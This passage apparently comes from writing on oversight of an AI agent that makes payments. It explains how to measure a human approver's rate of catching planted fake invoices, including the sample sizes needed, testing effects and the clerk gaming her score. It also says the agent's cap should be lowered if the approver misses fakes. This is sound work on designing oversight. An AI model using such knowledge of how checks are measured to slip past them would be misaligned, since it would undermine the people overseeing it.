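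The manufacturer would need months to measure reliably how many planted invoices the clerk catches. If she reviewed all 200 payments a week and about 3% were fakes, she would see 100 fakes in about four months. If she stopped 80 of them, her true catch rate for fakes of that kind would probably be between 71% and 87%.

Selective approval makes the reviewer's catch rate harder to measure. With 11 real payments and two fakes a week, she would take almost a year to see 100 fakes. The company could test her in separate sessions, but she would then know she was being tested and would probably look harder than usual.

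Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may try to improve their score rather than their reviewing. A clerk whose bonus depends on catching fakes could learn what the fakes look like, or refuse every payment that seems slightly odd. The company should replace the fakes regularly and count how many genuine payments she refuses. If she catches few fakes, it should first give her more time and better information. If she still misses most of them, her approval isn't protecting those payments, and the company should lower the agent's cap or have a person make the payments.
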